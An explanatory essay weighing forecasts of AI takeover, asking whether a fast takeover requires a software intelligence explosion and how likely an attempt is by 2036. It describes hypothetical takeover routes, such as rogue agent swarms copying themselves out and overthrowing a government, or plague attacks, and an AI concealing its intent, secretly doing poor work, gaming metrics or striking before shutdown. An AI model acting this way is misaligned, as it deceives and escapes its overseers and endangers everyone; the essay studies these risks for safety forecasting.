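# Does a fast AI takeover require a software intelligence explosion, and how likely is an attempt within ten years?

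## What is being asked

In an AI takeover, AI systems would gain lasting control over the world's major decisions against human wishes, whether or not people died. Some researchers think one could come very soon. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and formerly led AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, told the podcast host Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks AI powerful enough to take over is unlikely to exist within the next few years.

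Many of the short forecasts assume a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates because AI improves AI software, while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. The two questions here are whether a fast takeover requires such an explosion, and how likely it is that an AI will attempt to take over the world by about 2036.

The answer to the first affects the answer to the second. Erdil told Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, that his main difference with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, is how much each believes in the explosion. Erdil gives it 10–20% over the next three years and puts Kokotajlo above 50%. If a takeover soon requires an explosion, Erdil's doubt carries straight over to the takeover. If it doesn't, his doubt matters less. The arithmetic is short:

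P(takeover) = P(explosion) × P(takeover, given an explosion) + P(no explosion) × P(takeover, given no explosion)

As an invented example, suppose a takeover within ten years has a 40% chance if an explosion happens and no chance otherwise. Someone who gives the explosion a 50% chance would put the takeover at 20%, and someone who gives it 15% would put the takeover at 6%. If the chance of a takeover without an explosion is instead 20%, the same two people would arrive at 30% and 23%. They still disagree as much about the explosion, but their takeover estimates are now 7 percentage points apart instead of 14.

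### The software loop and the two wider loops

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a machine better than itself, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

AI can improve through better software, better chips or more chips. Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), treat these as separate feedback loops.

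In the software loop, AI does the research and engineering of a company like OpenAI. It finds better training algorithms, produces better synthetic data and improves models after training. The next model is more capable, so it does the next round of research better. None of this requires additional chips. In the chip technology loop, AI does the design and research work of firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, and existing factories then make better chips. In the chip production loop, robots mine the materials and build and run the factories, so the number of chips grows too.

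Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect AI to automate the software loop first, then chip research, then chip production. Software work is entirely virtual, and AI companies can generate training data for it from their own operations. Chip research is harder for outsiders to learn, because much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice and the experiments are physical. Chip production needs advanced robotics, which has been slow to arrive. The delays lengthen in the same order. Since the earlier loops probably keep running when a later one starts, they distinguish three kinds of explosion.

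| Explosion | What AI must automate | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | All AI research | Training a new model (about 3 months) | ~50% | ~10¹²-fold |
| AI-technology | AI research and chip research | Fitting out factories and printing new chips (many months) | ~75% | ~10¹⁸-fold |
| Full-stack | All of the above and the physical making of chips | Building new factories (years) | ~90% | ~10²³-fold, using energy captured on Earth |

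Effective compute means computing power adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it. The paper calls its numbers very rough. The percentages leave out human obstacles such as regulation or war, so the overall chances are lower. Progress accelerates only if each doubling of research input yields more than a doubling of output, and the evidence for that is weakest in the software loop.

So a person can reject a software intelligence explosion and still expect another kind. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill find one such scenario fairly plausible. In it, the first two feedback loops are too weak to accelerate by themselves, but a full-stack explosion starts at about the pace of AI progress in 2020–2024 and speeds up until capacity doubles in months or less.

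The difference between the loops matters for takeover partly because some would give more warning than others. Greenblatt and Mallen, two AI safety researchers, give the example of OpenAI selling its AI's labour to ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, and greatly speeding up chip production. The whole world would see how powerful AI had become. New factories would take time to build, and ASML and the Dutch government would gain a say in what happened next. An explosion confined to software could happen entirely inside one company, with far fewer outsiders able to notice or object.

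Recursive self-improvement, a looser term that often appears in the same discussions, means AI systems doing the research that produces their more capable successors, at whatever speed. It can happen without an explosion. An AI company could hand all of its research to AI and see progress speed up once, then settle at the new pace or slow down again.

### Necessary, sufficient, or only a help

People who say that takeover forecasts "depend on" an explosion may mean any of these:

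- An explosion is necessary: without one, no fast takeover happens.
- An explosion is sufficient: once one happens, a takeover follows.
- An explosion makes a fast takeover more likely than it would otherwise be.

In the equation above, the claim of necessity means that the chance of takeover without an explosion is zero or close to it, and the claim of sufficiency means that the chance with an explosion is near 1. The third claim is only that takeover is more likely with an explosion than without one, which is much easier to defend.

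Greenblatt and Mallen see a software explosion as an important part of how the future may go, but they deny that AI must go through one to become able to take over. For instance, AI labour might give software research a one-time boost that doesn't compound but is large enough to bring AI past the dangerous level. They also think an explosion might not be enough, because without many more chips it might run too slowly or leave the company developing the AI behind its competitors.

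An explosion might also fail to lead to a takeover because the very powerful AI it produces does what its developers want. Christiano thinks humans would quite likely lose control of their AI systems at some point during a rapid explosion. Yet he gives about a one in three chance of superintelligence (AI far better than humans at almost everything) within a year if developers do not slow down, and only roughly a 10% chance of a takeover in that year. Dividing one figure by the other would be a mistake because they rest on different assumptions. He puts the takeover risk significantly above 10% if developers press on at full speed.

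Whether a takeover requires an explosion depends on how capable AI would become through ordinary progress alone, and on how much capability a takeover needs. Measurements of how strongly AI research feeds on itself help predict whether an explosion will happen, but they don't show whether a takeover could happen without one. The answer also depends on the deadline. An explosion might be necessary for a takeover by 2029 but not for one by 2036, because chips and algorithms would have had seven more years to improve at their usual rate.

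### Two meanings of "fast"

A "fast" AI takeover can mean one that happens within a short time from today, or one that happens shortly after AI reaches human level. Forecasters usually use "timelines" for when AI will reach a given level, and "takeoff" for its progress around and beyond human level.

A "fast" takeover can mean one that happens soon, or one that happens shortly after AI first matches human experts across the board. If AI reaches that level in 2027 and takes control in 2035, the takeover is fast only in the first sense. A takeover in 2046 by AI that reached that level in 2045 would be fast only in the second. A software explosion, in which AI improves AI software in a feedback loop, would mainly shorten the time from human-level AI to AI capable of taking control. It can bring a takeover before 2036 only if AI becomes good enough at AI research to start that loop well before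 then.

Actual forecasts mix timing with speed. Greenblatt told Patel that he expected AI to fully automate AI research around 2030 or 2031, and that AI able to beat every human on the job would probably follow within a year. Yet his median date for the later milestone was around 2033. He pointed out that the gap between two median dates can be larger than the median gap between the milestones. Subtracting one published date from another may therefore mislead readers about how fast the forecaster expects AI to improve.

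One kind of speed may even make the other less likely. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a slow takeoff is more likely if human-level AI comes soon. One reason is that only a few companies now work at the frontier, so they could more easily agree to go slowly.

Forecasters also use different start and end points for takeoff. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* measures it from human-level AI to superintelligence. Davidson's earlier report for Open Philanthropy starts sooner, when AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when it could do all of them. A takeoff that lasts months by Bostrom's measure could last years by Davidson's. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several possible end points, including the arrival of an AI with particular abilities, the moment when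 humans drop out of AI research, a visible takeover, everyone's death, and the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. The point of no return could come well before a visible takeover.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the history of the dispute, traces the present camps to a 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to change the world gradually over decades, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, who expected the change to take a few years at most. Christiano took up the gradualist side in 2018 and debated Yudkowsky in 2021. Christiano had proposed a test of whether takeoff is gradual: whether world output, which doubles about every 25 years, would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He expected that it would, because slightly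 weaker AI would come before incredibly powerful AI and would already transform the economy. In the transcript of their debate, Yudkowsky answered that growth might stay near 5% a year until everyone suddenly died. He argued that regulators could keep weaker AI out of the economy, and that some technologies, such as the first nuclear reactor, have little effect until they cross a threshold. Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, according to the essay. He also thought AI would change the world sooner in a gradual takeoff than in a fast one.

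### Wish, attempt, success and extinction

A probability of "AI takeover" may refer to any of several events. An AI might have goals that a takeover would serve but not act on them. It might attempt a takeover, meaning it deliberately acts to gain control. The attempt might succeed or fail, and a successful takeover might or might not end in human extinction.

The 2021 dispute already covered the difference between wanting to take over and attempting it. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI that could hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators would start nothing, because it would not want to get caught, but an AI certain of hiding everything would strike. On this reasoning, years without an attempt are weak evidence that no AI wants to make one. But this assumes the AI judges its chances well. A weaker or more reckless AI might try early and fail, and its attempt would count in full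 towards the ten-year question.

A software intelligence explosion might be necessary for a takeover to succeed but not for an AI to attempt one. If so, doubt about the explosion would greatly lower the probability of a takeover by 2036 but would lower the probability of an attempt much less. The size of the difference depends on how often an AI would act before it was takeover-capable, meaning that it had a substantial chance of winning. Researchers dispute where to set that threshold.

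Extinction is a different event from an attempted takeover. According to *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. That estimate can't be converted into a probability of an attempt. An AI could take over and leave people alive, which would make takeover more likely than extinction. Hubinger's estimate may also include cases where people use AI to kill on a vast scale without any AI seeking power. Kokotajlo made the same distinction when Patel introduced him as someone who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone within a few years. He replied that he doesn't expect everyone to be dead in a couple of years. He thinks misaligned AIs, whose goals differ from those their developers intended, will probably be in control by then unless AI companies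 slow down substantially.

Humans could also lose control without any takeover attempt. Firms and governments might hand one task after another to AI because it does the work better, until they could no longer take the work back. *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who describes the beginning of such a path. AI agents come to run the AI company and the development of later AI, while governments and militaries grow dependent on them. In Cotra's version, a rogue group of agents can then seize power by force, which Steckler considers unlikely. The dependence could grow even without a seizure of power. Somebody would have consented to each transfer, even if nobody had wanted the result, and no single day would mark the takeover. A forecast of takeover attempts by 2036 excludes this possibility, so a forecaster can consistently give a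 low probability to an attempt and a higher one to humans losing control.

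## The view that a takeover soon depends on a software explosion

Most people who expect an AI takeover within the next few years do so because they think a software explosion is close. Erdil, who thinks such an explosion is unlikely, told Patel that this belief divides him from both Christiano and Kokotajlo.

Nikola Jurkovic argues similarly in a LessWrong post, *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (2026). He puts the median date of superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody intervenes to slow development. The catastrophe he wants to avert would occur if the leading company failed to solve alignment, meaning making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, during an intelligence explosion.

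The premise is common well beyond these few people. Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, quotes the AI researcher Richard Ngo as saying that much of the AI safety community is preparing for an explosion within a few years. Lambert is more doubtful. He grants that OpenAI and Anthropic now run thousands of AI agents productively, but he thinks San Francisco's competitive AI scene amplifies every worry, and he notes that the main risks debated in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive when forecast.

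His point about a shared culture has some merit, because several of the November 2026 forecasts also share a piece of evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported early that month that AI progress inside Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Christiano, Jurkovic and the AI Futures Project all cite the report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate investigations would be.

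### Christiano's argument

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, finds Christiano's present picture close to the one he might have drawn in 2016, apart from the timing. It runs as follows:

1. AI takes over a growing share of the work of developing AI.
2. The labour going into AI research rapidly increases in both quantity and quality.
3. Within perhaps a year, companies build superintelligence.
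4. Somewhere along the way, they lose control of the systems they are producing.
5. They find it costly to slow down, because thieves could take whatever they hold back.

Automation raises the quantity of labour because a company can run thousands of copies of an AI that can do a researcher's job. It raises the quality because training a better model improves every copy. This software loop explains how Christiano can take a deadline of months seriously. He says it is urgent to find out whether AI that could overthrow the government is three, six or twelve months away.

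As evidence of the pace of recent work, he pointed to METR's report and to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems produced in about a month, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). The mathematical results show AI doing original work very quickly, but they are weaker evidence about AI research. A proof is either right or wrong, while a promising training method may take weeks of computing to test and may fail on a larger model.

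In his interview with Patel, Christiano disputed the idea that an AI trained only inside a data centre would be helpless in the physical and political world. He thinks such a system could still have abilities that left humans very little chance of competing with it or controlling it.

Christiano expects humans to lose control because nobody has a dependable method for preventing it. He thinks no current approach has better than even odds of letting humans control superintelligence, and the hope is that AI systems will work out a solution during the explosion. He also doubts that companies assess risk well enough to notice when things start to go wrong. Häggström (2026) summarises the sequence Christiano has in mind in *Timelines are getting crazy short*. A swarm of rogue agents gains effective control of the company that built it and copies itself to outside computers. Billions of copies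 then take over the infrastructure of the internet and overthrow the US government.

A company that saw this coming could in principle stop, but Christiano thinks weak security makes stopping risky. If a company built very powerful AI and delayed its release for safety, the model or the methods behind it might well leak, and an adversary such as China could use them to race ahead. He told Patel that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently broken into both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. Constantin reports that they reached Slack or OpenAI's shared code, with enough access to extract most of the work on algorithms.

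Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms now and fix their security first, which he thinks would take months at least and possibly six to twelve. He admits few people share this view. He also thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it.

In Christiano's argument, the explosion matters because it would bring superintelligence within about a year and because it may make AI systems dangerous before companies can secure them. If progress were slower, companies would have the six to twelve months they need to do that, and they would lose less by slowing down later. Christiano described this as his main worry "for the very short term", so it doesn't imply that a takeover in 2034 would also need an explosion.

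### The AI Futures Project's forecast

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give dates for a similar path in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They work at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and include Kokotajlo. All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, assuming nobody substantially and deliberately slows development. They roughly mean AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than have the world's best researchers work without AI. As recently as August 2026, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

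They also give a 35–65% chance that a broader milestone, top-expert-dominating AI, arrives before 2028. Such AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

The biggest reason for the change was METR's report. From it, Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI has sped up AI progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. That is a larger effect than making every employee 1.7 times as productive, since research also needs computing power, which extra labour doesn't supply. Their estimate also puts the real world about five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published that scenario, 2027 was their most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later.

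The new forecast draws on several methods:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste" (skill at choosing what to try) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff members' own reports of how much AI multiplies their labour | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
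| Extend the growing boost to research from each extra point on a general index of AI capabilities | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model, assuming a software explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

Most of these dates don't assume an explosion. The extrapolations of research taste, labour uplift and Anthropic's automation levels all leave out any further speed-up from automation, and they still give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Someone could accept them all and think that AI research, once automated, would continue at its present fast pace. The view depends on an explosion for the next step, the quick move from an AI that excels at AI research to one that excels at everything. Davidson's model, for example, gives superintelligence in about a year only if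 the software loop accelerates.

The earliest date in the table is also the least reliable. Less than three months before, even in Kokotajlo's version of the full model, the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026 was under 4%. The February median therefore comes from a small and unusual set of runs in a model whose recent forecast was badly wrong. When the forecasters also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the dates moved later, because the growth since then looked less steep. They posted the forecast quickly and said it might contain modelling errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

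Mowshowitz agrees with the direction but thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not. He would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slowed down. He worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He thinks a plan that fails if events take longer is as bad as one that assumes there is plenty of time.

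Lifland and colleagues fear an outcome after the milestone that closely resembles Christiano's account. They think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that using a misaligned one for recursive self-improvement would put humanity in an extremely bad position. They also think China could probably steal the training recipe and maybe the model itself. They want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

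### Erdil's doubt and Kokotajlo's reply

In the explosion Erdil describes, computing power and data stay roughly fixed, apart from the synthetic data that AI can generate. The loop then has to continue through many successive tenfold improvements before it fizzles out. He loosely suggested that the result might be ten years of progress in six months.

He told Patel that the evidence doesn't justify high confidence in this, so he gives it a 10–20% chance over three years. His median date for full automation is 2040.

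A one-time tripling of the pace of research would not count as an explosion in his sense. The evidence that AI already speeds up research comes from partial automation, because no company has yet handed all its research to AI. That evidence doesn't settle whether the feedback loop would last under full automation.

Kokotajlo reaches his figure of over 50% in stages. He thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, though it could take until 2028 or 2029. After that, progress would more likely than not accelerate a lot. As it does, he expects AI's current limitations, such as needing far more data than a person, to disappear fairly quickly, and the resulting AI to learn fast and flexibly from all sorts of experience.

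The probabilities of these stages multiply, so each has to be well above 50% for the total to stay above 50%. For example, an 80% chance of full automation by the end of 2029 and a 70% chance of strong acceleration afterwards would give 56%. If both were 60%, the total would be 36%, which is not far from the top of Erdil's range. Kokotajlo's forecast of misaligned AI in control requires a third high probability, that an explosion would end in a loss of control. Erdil and Kokotajlo also disagree about whether powerful AI would treat people well, so their takeover forecasts would still differ somewhat even if they agreed about the explosion.

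Patel, who interviewed them both, expects superintelligence by 2030, and his reasons add detail to part of Kokotajlo's case. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) concedes that current AI is worse than people at almost everything they do at work. It can solve famous mathematical problems, but it can't edit his videos. He thinks this matters less than it seems, because AI only needs to become good at AI research, and better AI research then improves everything else. He imagines as much progress in one year as from GPT-3 to GPT-6.

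Patel's scenario is milder than Erdil's. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-6 in 2026, so Patel's scenario would fit about six years of progress into one year. Erdil's would fit ten years into six months, which is more than three times as fast. A person might give Erdil's scenario a 15% chance and Patel's a much higher one without contradiction.

Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objected that AI can only improve on a metric that somebody has defined. She thinks most of the work of making general AI is turning vague goals into measures that AI can't game, and building the data and training environments for them. Patel answered that AI research already has objective measures. Researchers can test how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. He added that good ideas work beyond the task they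 were invented for. His example was the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Researchers invented it to improve translation, and it also worked for generating text and images.

He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, had compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs. The data had improved mainly through better filtering and synthetic generation, which machine-learning researchers do without expertise in any other field. This suggests that AI could keep getting more out of Erdil's fixed pool of data. But the study covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Wu's objection is strongest for the later stages, where companies build practice tasks for skills that nobody knows how to score.

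### Would misalignment slow the research?

One argument against a software explosion is that misalignment would slow recursive self-improvement. If alignment is very hard, an AI doing AI research would face the same problem as its makers, because the successor it was building might not share its goals. Erdil and Kokotajlo discussed this idea in their conversation with Patel. Eight days later, frmsaul (2026) presented a version of it on LessWrong, in *Alignment might be hard for us and easy for them*, to answer it.

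In this version, the brake gets stronger as AI improves. A smarter system better understands how hard alignment is, so it slows capabilities work until it can align its successor, or refuses to build one at all. The explosion then stalls or never starts. The people most worried about takeover believe alignment is hard, and that belief also gives them a reason to expect a slower explosion.

frmsaul thinks this could well happen but finds it easy to imagine the opposite. Alignment might be hard for humans and easy for machines because human values are unusually narrow. People are comfortable only within a small range of temperatures, while robots can work in a much wider one, and values may be similar. A future with nearly everything humans care about could still be terrible if one piece were missing, for instance if everyone lived through exactly the same pleasant simulated life. An AI with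 less exacting goals might be satisfied with a successor whose goals only roughly matched its own. It would then have little reason to wait.

The argument also depends on the AI having some influence over the pace of research. If a model openly refused to build a successor, its developer could retrain it or give the work to another model that didn't refuse. This would at least warn the developer that its AI had goals of its own. If the AI secretly did poor work instead, research might slow down, but the developer would already have an AI acting against it.

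Misalignment could also slow research if an AI games its metrics. Some of its results would look like progress but not be, and people would have to spend time finding the errors. Wu's complaint about gaming therefore counts against a fast explosion, and Patel's list of hard measures is the natural reply. Unlike the refusal argument, this one doesn't require the AI to have long-term goals, only a habit of taking shortcuts. Gaming would slow research most while humans can still catch the shortcuts.

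Neither brake makes a takeover impossible. An AI that delayed building a successor until it had solved alignment could then build one loyal to it rather than to its developers. The delay could affect a three-year forecast a good deal, but a ten-year one much less.

### Three years or ten

Erdil's estimate of 10–20% covers three years. If the yearly chance stayed the same, the chance over ten years would be about 30–52%. So even on Erdil's skeptical estimate, an explosion by 2036 could be roughly as likely as Kokotajlo thinks one is by 2029.

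Whether the yearly chance stays the same depends on the reason for doubting an explosion. One person may think the loop would accelerate but that AI is not yet good enough to start it. Each year without an explosion then mostly postpones it, so the chance over ten years should be much higher than over three. Another person may think the loop is too weak to accelerate however good AI becomes. If companies automated all their research in 2029 and progress sped up only slightly, that would confirm this doubt, and the chance for the following years should fall.

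Erdil's stated reason is of the latter kind, since he questions the evidence for a long-running loop. His median of 2040 for full automation fits a chance of an explosion that falls over time or starts near the bottom of his range. If an explosion soon led to full automation, a steady 20% chance every three years would make full automation more likely than not well before 2040. His figures still leave a large probability inside the ten-year window. A straight line from about 15% in late 2029 to 50% in 2040 gives somewhat under 40% in late 2036. This is only a rough estimate, because full automation and an explosion are different events, and a takeover might need less than full automation or more than an explosion.

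People who doubt a software explosion can still expect AI to transform the economy. In 2025 Erdil told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he expected AI able to do everything a remote worker can do around 2045. Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a listing for that episode, describes him and his fellow guest Tamay Besiroglu as finding an intelligence explosion implausible. Yet both were convinced that the economy would eventually double every year or two. In such an economy, AI would do an enormous share of all work without a software explosion. They put this more than ten years away because of how long they thought it would take without a software explosion, which is a separate judgement from their doubt that one will happen.

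The step from human-level to superhuman AI may not need the loop either. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) base much of their case for danger on AI moving quickly from human level to superintelligence. They write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. As evidence, they cite particular tasks at which computers overtook humans, such as Go. Within a year, AI went from never having won a match against a professional Go player to never losing one against the strongest professionals. AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of the game and surpassed human play within days.

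AlphaGo Zero passed human level at Go very quickly by playing against itself, using a learning algorithm that human engineers had fixed beforehand. It did not redesign its own software, so it shows that an AI can improve very fast without a software intelligence explosion. But Go has fixed rules and an exact score, and seizing power has neither, so the example doesn't show that a general AI would improve as fast.

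Doubt about a software explosion justifies doubt about a takeover within three years, at least in response to the forecasts by Christiano, Kokotajlo and Jurkovic, because none of them offers another route that is nearly as quick. It justifies much less doubt about a takeover within ten years. Someone who rejects the explosion and also thinks a takeover by 2036 is very unlikely must also believe either that a decade of better chips, larger training runs and ordinary algorithmic progress will not produce AI that could take over, or that such AI would not try.

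## The view that no software explosion is needed

A software explosion would let one company build dangerous AI quickly, in private, and with roughly the chips it already had. Greenblatt and Mallen prefer to ask about that outcome directly, whatever causes it. They ask whether a leading developer could keep up with its competitors and build takeover-capable AI before it had used AI to multiply chip production more than tenfold. Someone who doubts that a software explosion will happen would still have to rule out several other ways this could occur.

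### Why chip production is the dividing line

Greenblatt and Mallen mean a tenfold increase above the existing trend. Spending on chips rises every year and each dollar buys more computing power, so output could grow tenfold within a few years without meeting their condition. AI must also have caused the extra growth, either by working on chips or by earning the money for new factories. They don't count factories that switch from phone chips to AI chips, or a boom funded only by investors' enthusiasm.

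As in the ASML example, growth on that scale would take years, and it would give the world warning and outsiders a say. Greenblatt and Mallen suggest that ASML and the Netherlands might use their position to push for measures against a takeover. They would lose that chance if the developer could reach takeover-capable AI without them.

Chip production is only a rough guide to how much warning the world would get. Greenblatt and Mallen are unsure whether a smaller expansion, perhaps threefold, would have much the same effects. Even without a surge in chip production, people might notice powerful AI because it was doing a large share of office work. A slow route to takeover-capable AI could therefore fit their description and still give plenty of warning.

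Their question also covers cases where AI helps its developers, or a rival of the United States, take control of most resources, rather than seizing power for itself. They call an AI takeover-capable if it would have a better than 25% chance of success in a world where nobody else had powerful AI.

### Routes without an explosion

Ordinary progress might be fast at the stage that matters, because AI's abilities need not rise evenly with the chips and ideas that go into it. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes Yudkowsky's point that chimpanzees share 95% of human DNA but have nothing like human abilities. He took this as weak evidence of a threshold for general intelligence. If AI crosses a similar threshold, a normal year's improvement could take it from manageable to dangerous.

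The essay argues that this evidence is misleading. For most of its history, evolution favoured intelligence only indirectly and occasionally, and human intelligence grew rapidly once evolution briefly favoured it directly. AI companies have been trying to make their systems more intelligent all along, so there is less reason to expect a similar leap in AI.

A developer might instead buy far more chips of the kind factories already make. It would first need the revenue, or a demonstration good enough to attract investors. When Greenblatt and Mallen wrote, AI used about 15% of the output of the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker. Switching the rest to AI chips would have raised AI's share nearly sevenfold without any new factories. TSMC's total revenue was only about $100 billion a year, so AI companies could have paid for this long before they could pay for many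 new factories.

In practice there was less room than that. Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series from a research institute that tracks the chips and money behind AI, identifies advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025. The advanced lines make processor dies, which were not the bottleneck, so converting phone-chip lines would have produced more processors with too little memory to go with them.

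A developer can also take a larger share of the chips that already exist. Epoch AI points out that the top AI companies don't use most of the world's AI computing power, but two of them are increasing their share. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's computing power has recently grown about fourfold a year, while the world's supply grows about 2.5-fold. At those rates, a company's share rises 1.6-fold a year. A company that started with a tenth of the world's supply would need all of it within five years, so taking a larger share could speed up one developer for a few years but not for a decade.

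A single large algorithmic advance could also start a period of fast progress, since the easiest improvements to a new method usually come first. Greenblatt and Mallen give the example of OpenAI's o1 and o3, the 2024 models that reason at length before they answer. *The Epoch Brief* by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) gives some support for this example. It reports that AI has improved faster on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, since companies added reasoning in late 2024. But reasoning made the trend steeper without producing a sudden leap, so this route probably needs a larger advance than reasoning.

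Past technologies give some idea of when larger advances happen. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* attributes the gradual improvement of guns to many separate inventions that each helped a little. Powered flight came more suddenly, partly because so few people were working on it that the Wright brothers could make several breakthroughs in a row. Nuclear weapons came suddenly because a chain reaction doesn't happen at all until every part is in place. Enormous effort already goes into AI, so it resembles guns more than early flight. A leap in AI would require a missing piece without which the others achieve little.

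Automation might also speed up software research once, without starting a compounding loop. If it tripled the pace in 2030, each later year would bring three years' worth of software improvements at the old pace. Erdil doesn't count a one-time tripling as an explosion, so his 10–20% estimate excludes this case. This route also has the most direct evidence, because AI companies already report faster progress from partial automation. Computing power for experiments is again the main limit.

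Finally, slower progress from ordinary improvements in chips and algorithms could be enough for a takeover if the developer had no close competitors. Secrecy, regulation or some other form of government control might hold competitors back. At present the competition is close. In October 2026 Epoch AI put open-weight models, which anyone can download, only six to seven months behind closed models in cyber capabilities. An international pause could let one developer pull ahead if it secretly carried on.

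### How likely this is

Greenblatt and Mallen think there is about a 75% chance that developers could build takeover-capable AI without first massively expanding chip production, if AI that dominates top human experts arrives before 2040. They put the chance that developers will do so at about 60%. The figures are close because expanding chip production is slow and difficult, so a developer that could do without it probably would. Greenblatt and Mallen don't say whether the 60% carries the same condition, but if it does, developers would take this path in four out of five cases where they could. They said they were reasonably likely to change both figures after thinking more about what a takeover requires and how much a tenfold expansion would cost.

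The 75% includes software explosions, because an explosion is one way to reach dangerous AI without many more chips. In a reply to the same commenter, Greenblatt gave roughly a 50% chance that a software explosion is feasible, meaning one that brings more than about five years' worth of extra algorithmic progress. Even if every such explosion led to takeover-capable AI, explosions would account for at most 50 of the 75 percentage points, and the other 25 would have to come from cases where no such explosion is feasible.

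So by Greenblatt's estimates, takeover-capable AI has at least an even chance of being feasible without a software explosion or a surge in chips. This inference is rough because he didn't attach the 2040 condition to his 50%. But it suggests that a skeptic who rules out a software explosion and otherwise agrees with him should lower the 75% to about 50%, or lower it less if some explosions would not have been enough.

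The commenter thought the probabilities Greenblatt and Mallen gave were too high. In the past, AI has improved because companies scaled up chips, spending and algorithms together. Chip production has always grown more slowly than algorithms have improved, so past trends already reflect this. The commenter saw no reason why algorithms should suddenly matter more just as AI neared the ability to take over.

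Greenblatt replied by calculating how much software research would speed up further software research, which defends the explosion but not the other routes. The objection is strongest against a great algorithmic advance or a one-time speed-up, because both involve software pulling ahead of hardware. It is much weaker against the route through ordinary progress, because Greenblatt and Mallen's condition allows chip production to keep growing at its usual rate and excludes only a surge beyond it. If chips and algorithms continued to improve side by side and AI became takeover-capable in 2033, that would fit the commenter's view of history and would not involve an explosion.

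### Earlier arguments about how much of a lead is enough

The view that a takeover doesn't need an explosion predates today's language models. In 2016 many people expected a "hard takeoff", in which an AI quickly grows far beyond human intelligence and gains a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for enough superiority to achieve complete world domination. Sotala (2016) argued in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* that a hard takeoff would be sufficient for such an advantage but not necessary. He thought people should ask which skills an AI would need and how much better than humans it would have to be at them.

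An AI might need only a small edge in one crucial skill if attack is easier than defence in that field. Sotala's example is an AI that is good enough at biological warfare to overcome human defences and moderately good at production and logistics. It devastates society with plagues, then uses drone factories it bought legally to build its own infrastructure. The outcome would not depend on whether the AI could go on to improve itself a thousandfold.

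Sotala also explains why the edge might have to be larger. An AI that relies on power stations run by humans would lose its power supply if it destroyed the people who run them, so it must be able to rebuild as well as attack. An AI that cares about people now alive would need subtler methods, and probably more ability. But an AI that expects humans to shut it down might attack before it was sure it could rebuild.

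Vadim Kosoy, commenting on Sotala's post, added that the more of their infrastructure humans automated, the more easily an AI could survive without them. Slow progress would give humans longer to prepare their defences, but they would also spend that time building the machines an AI would need after a takeover.

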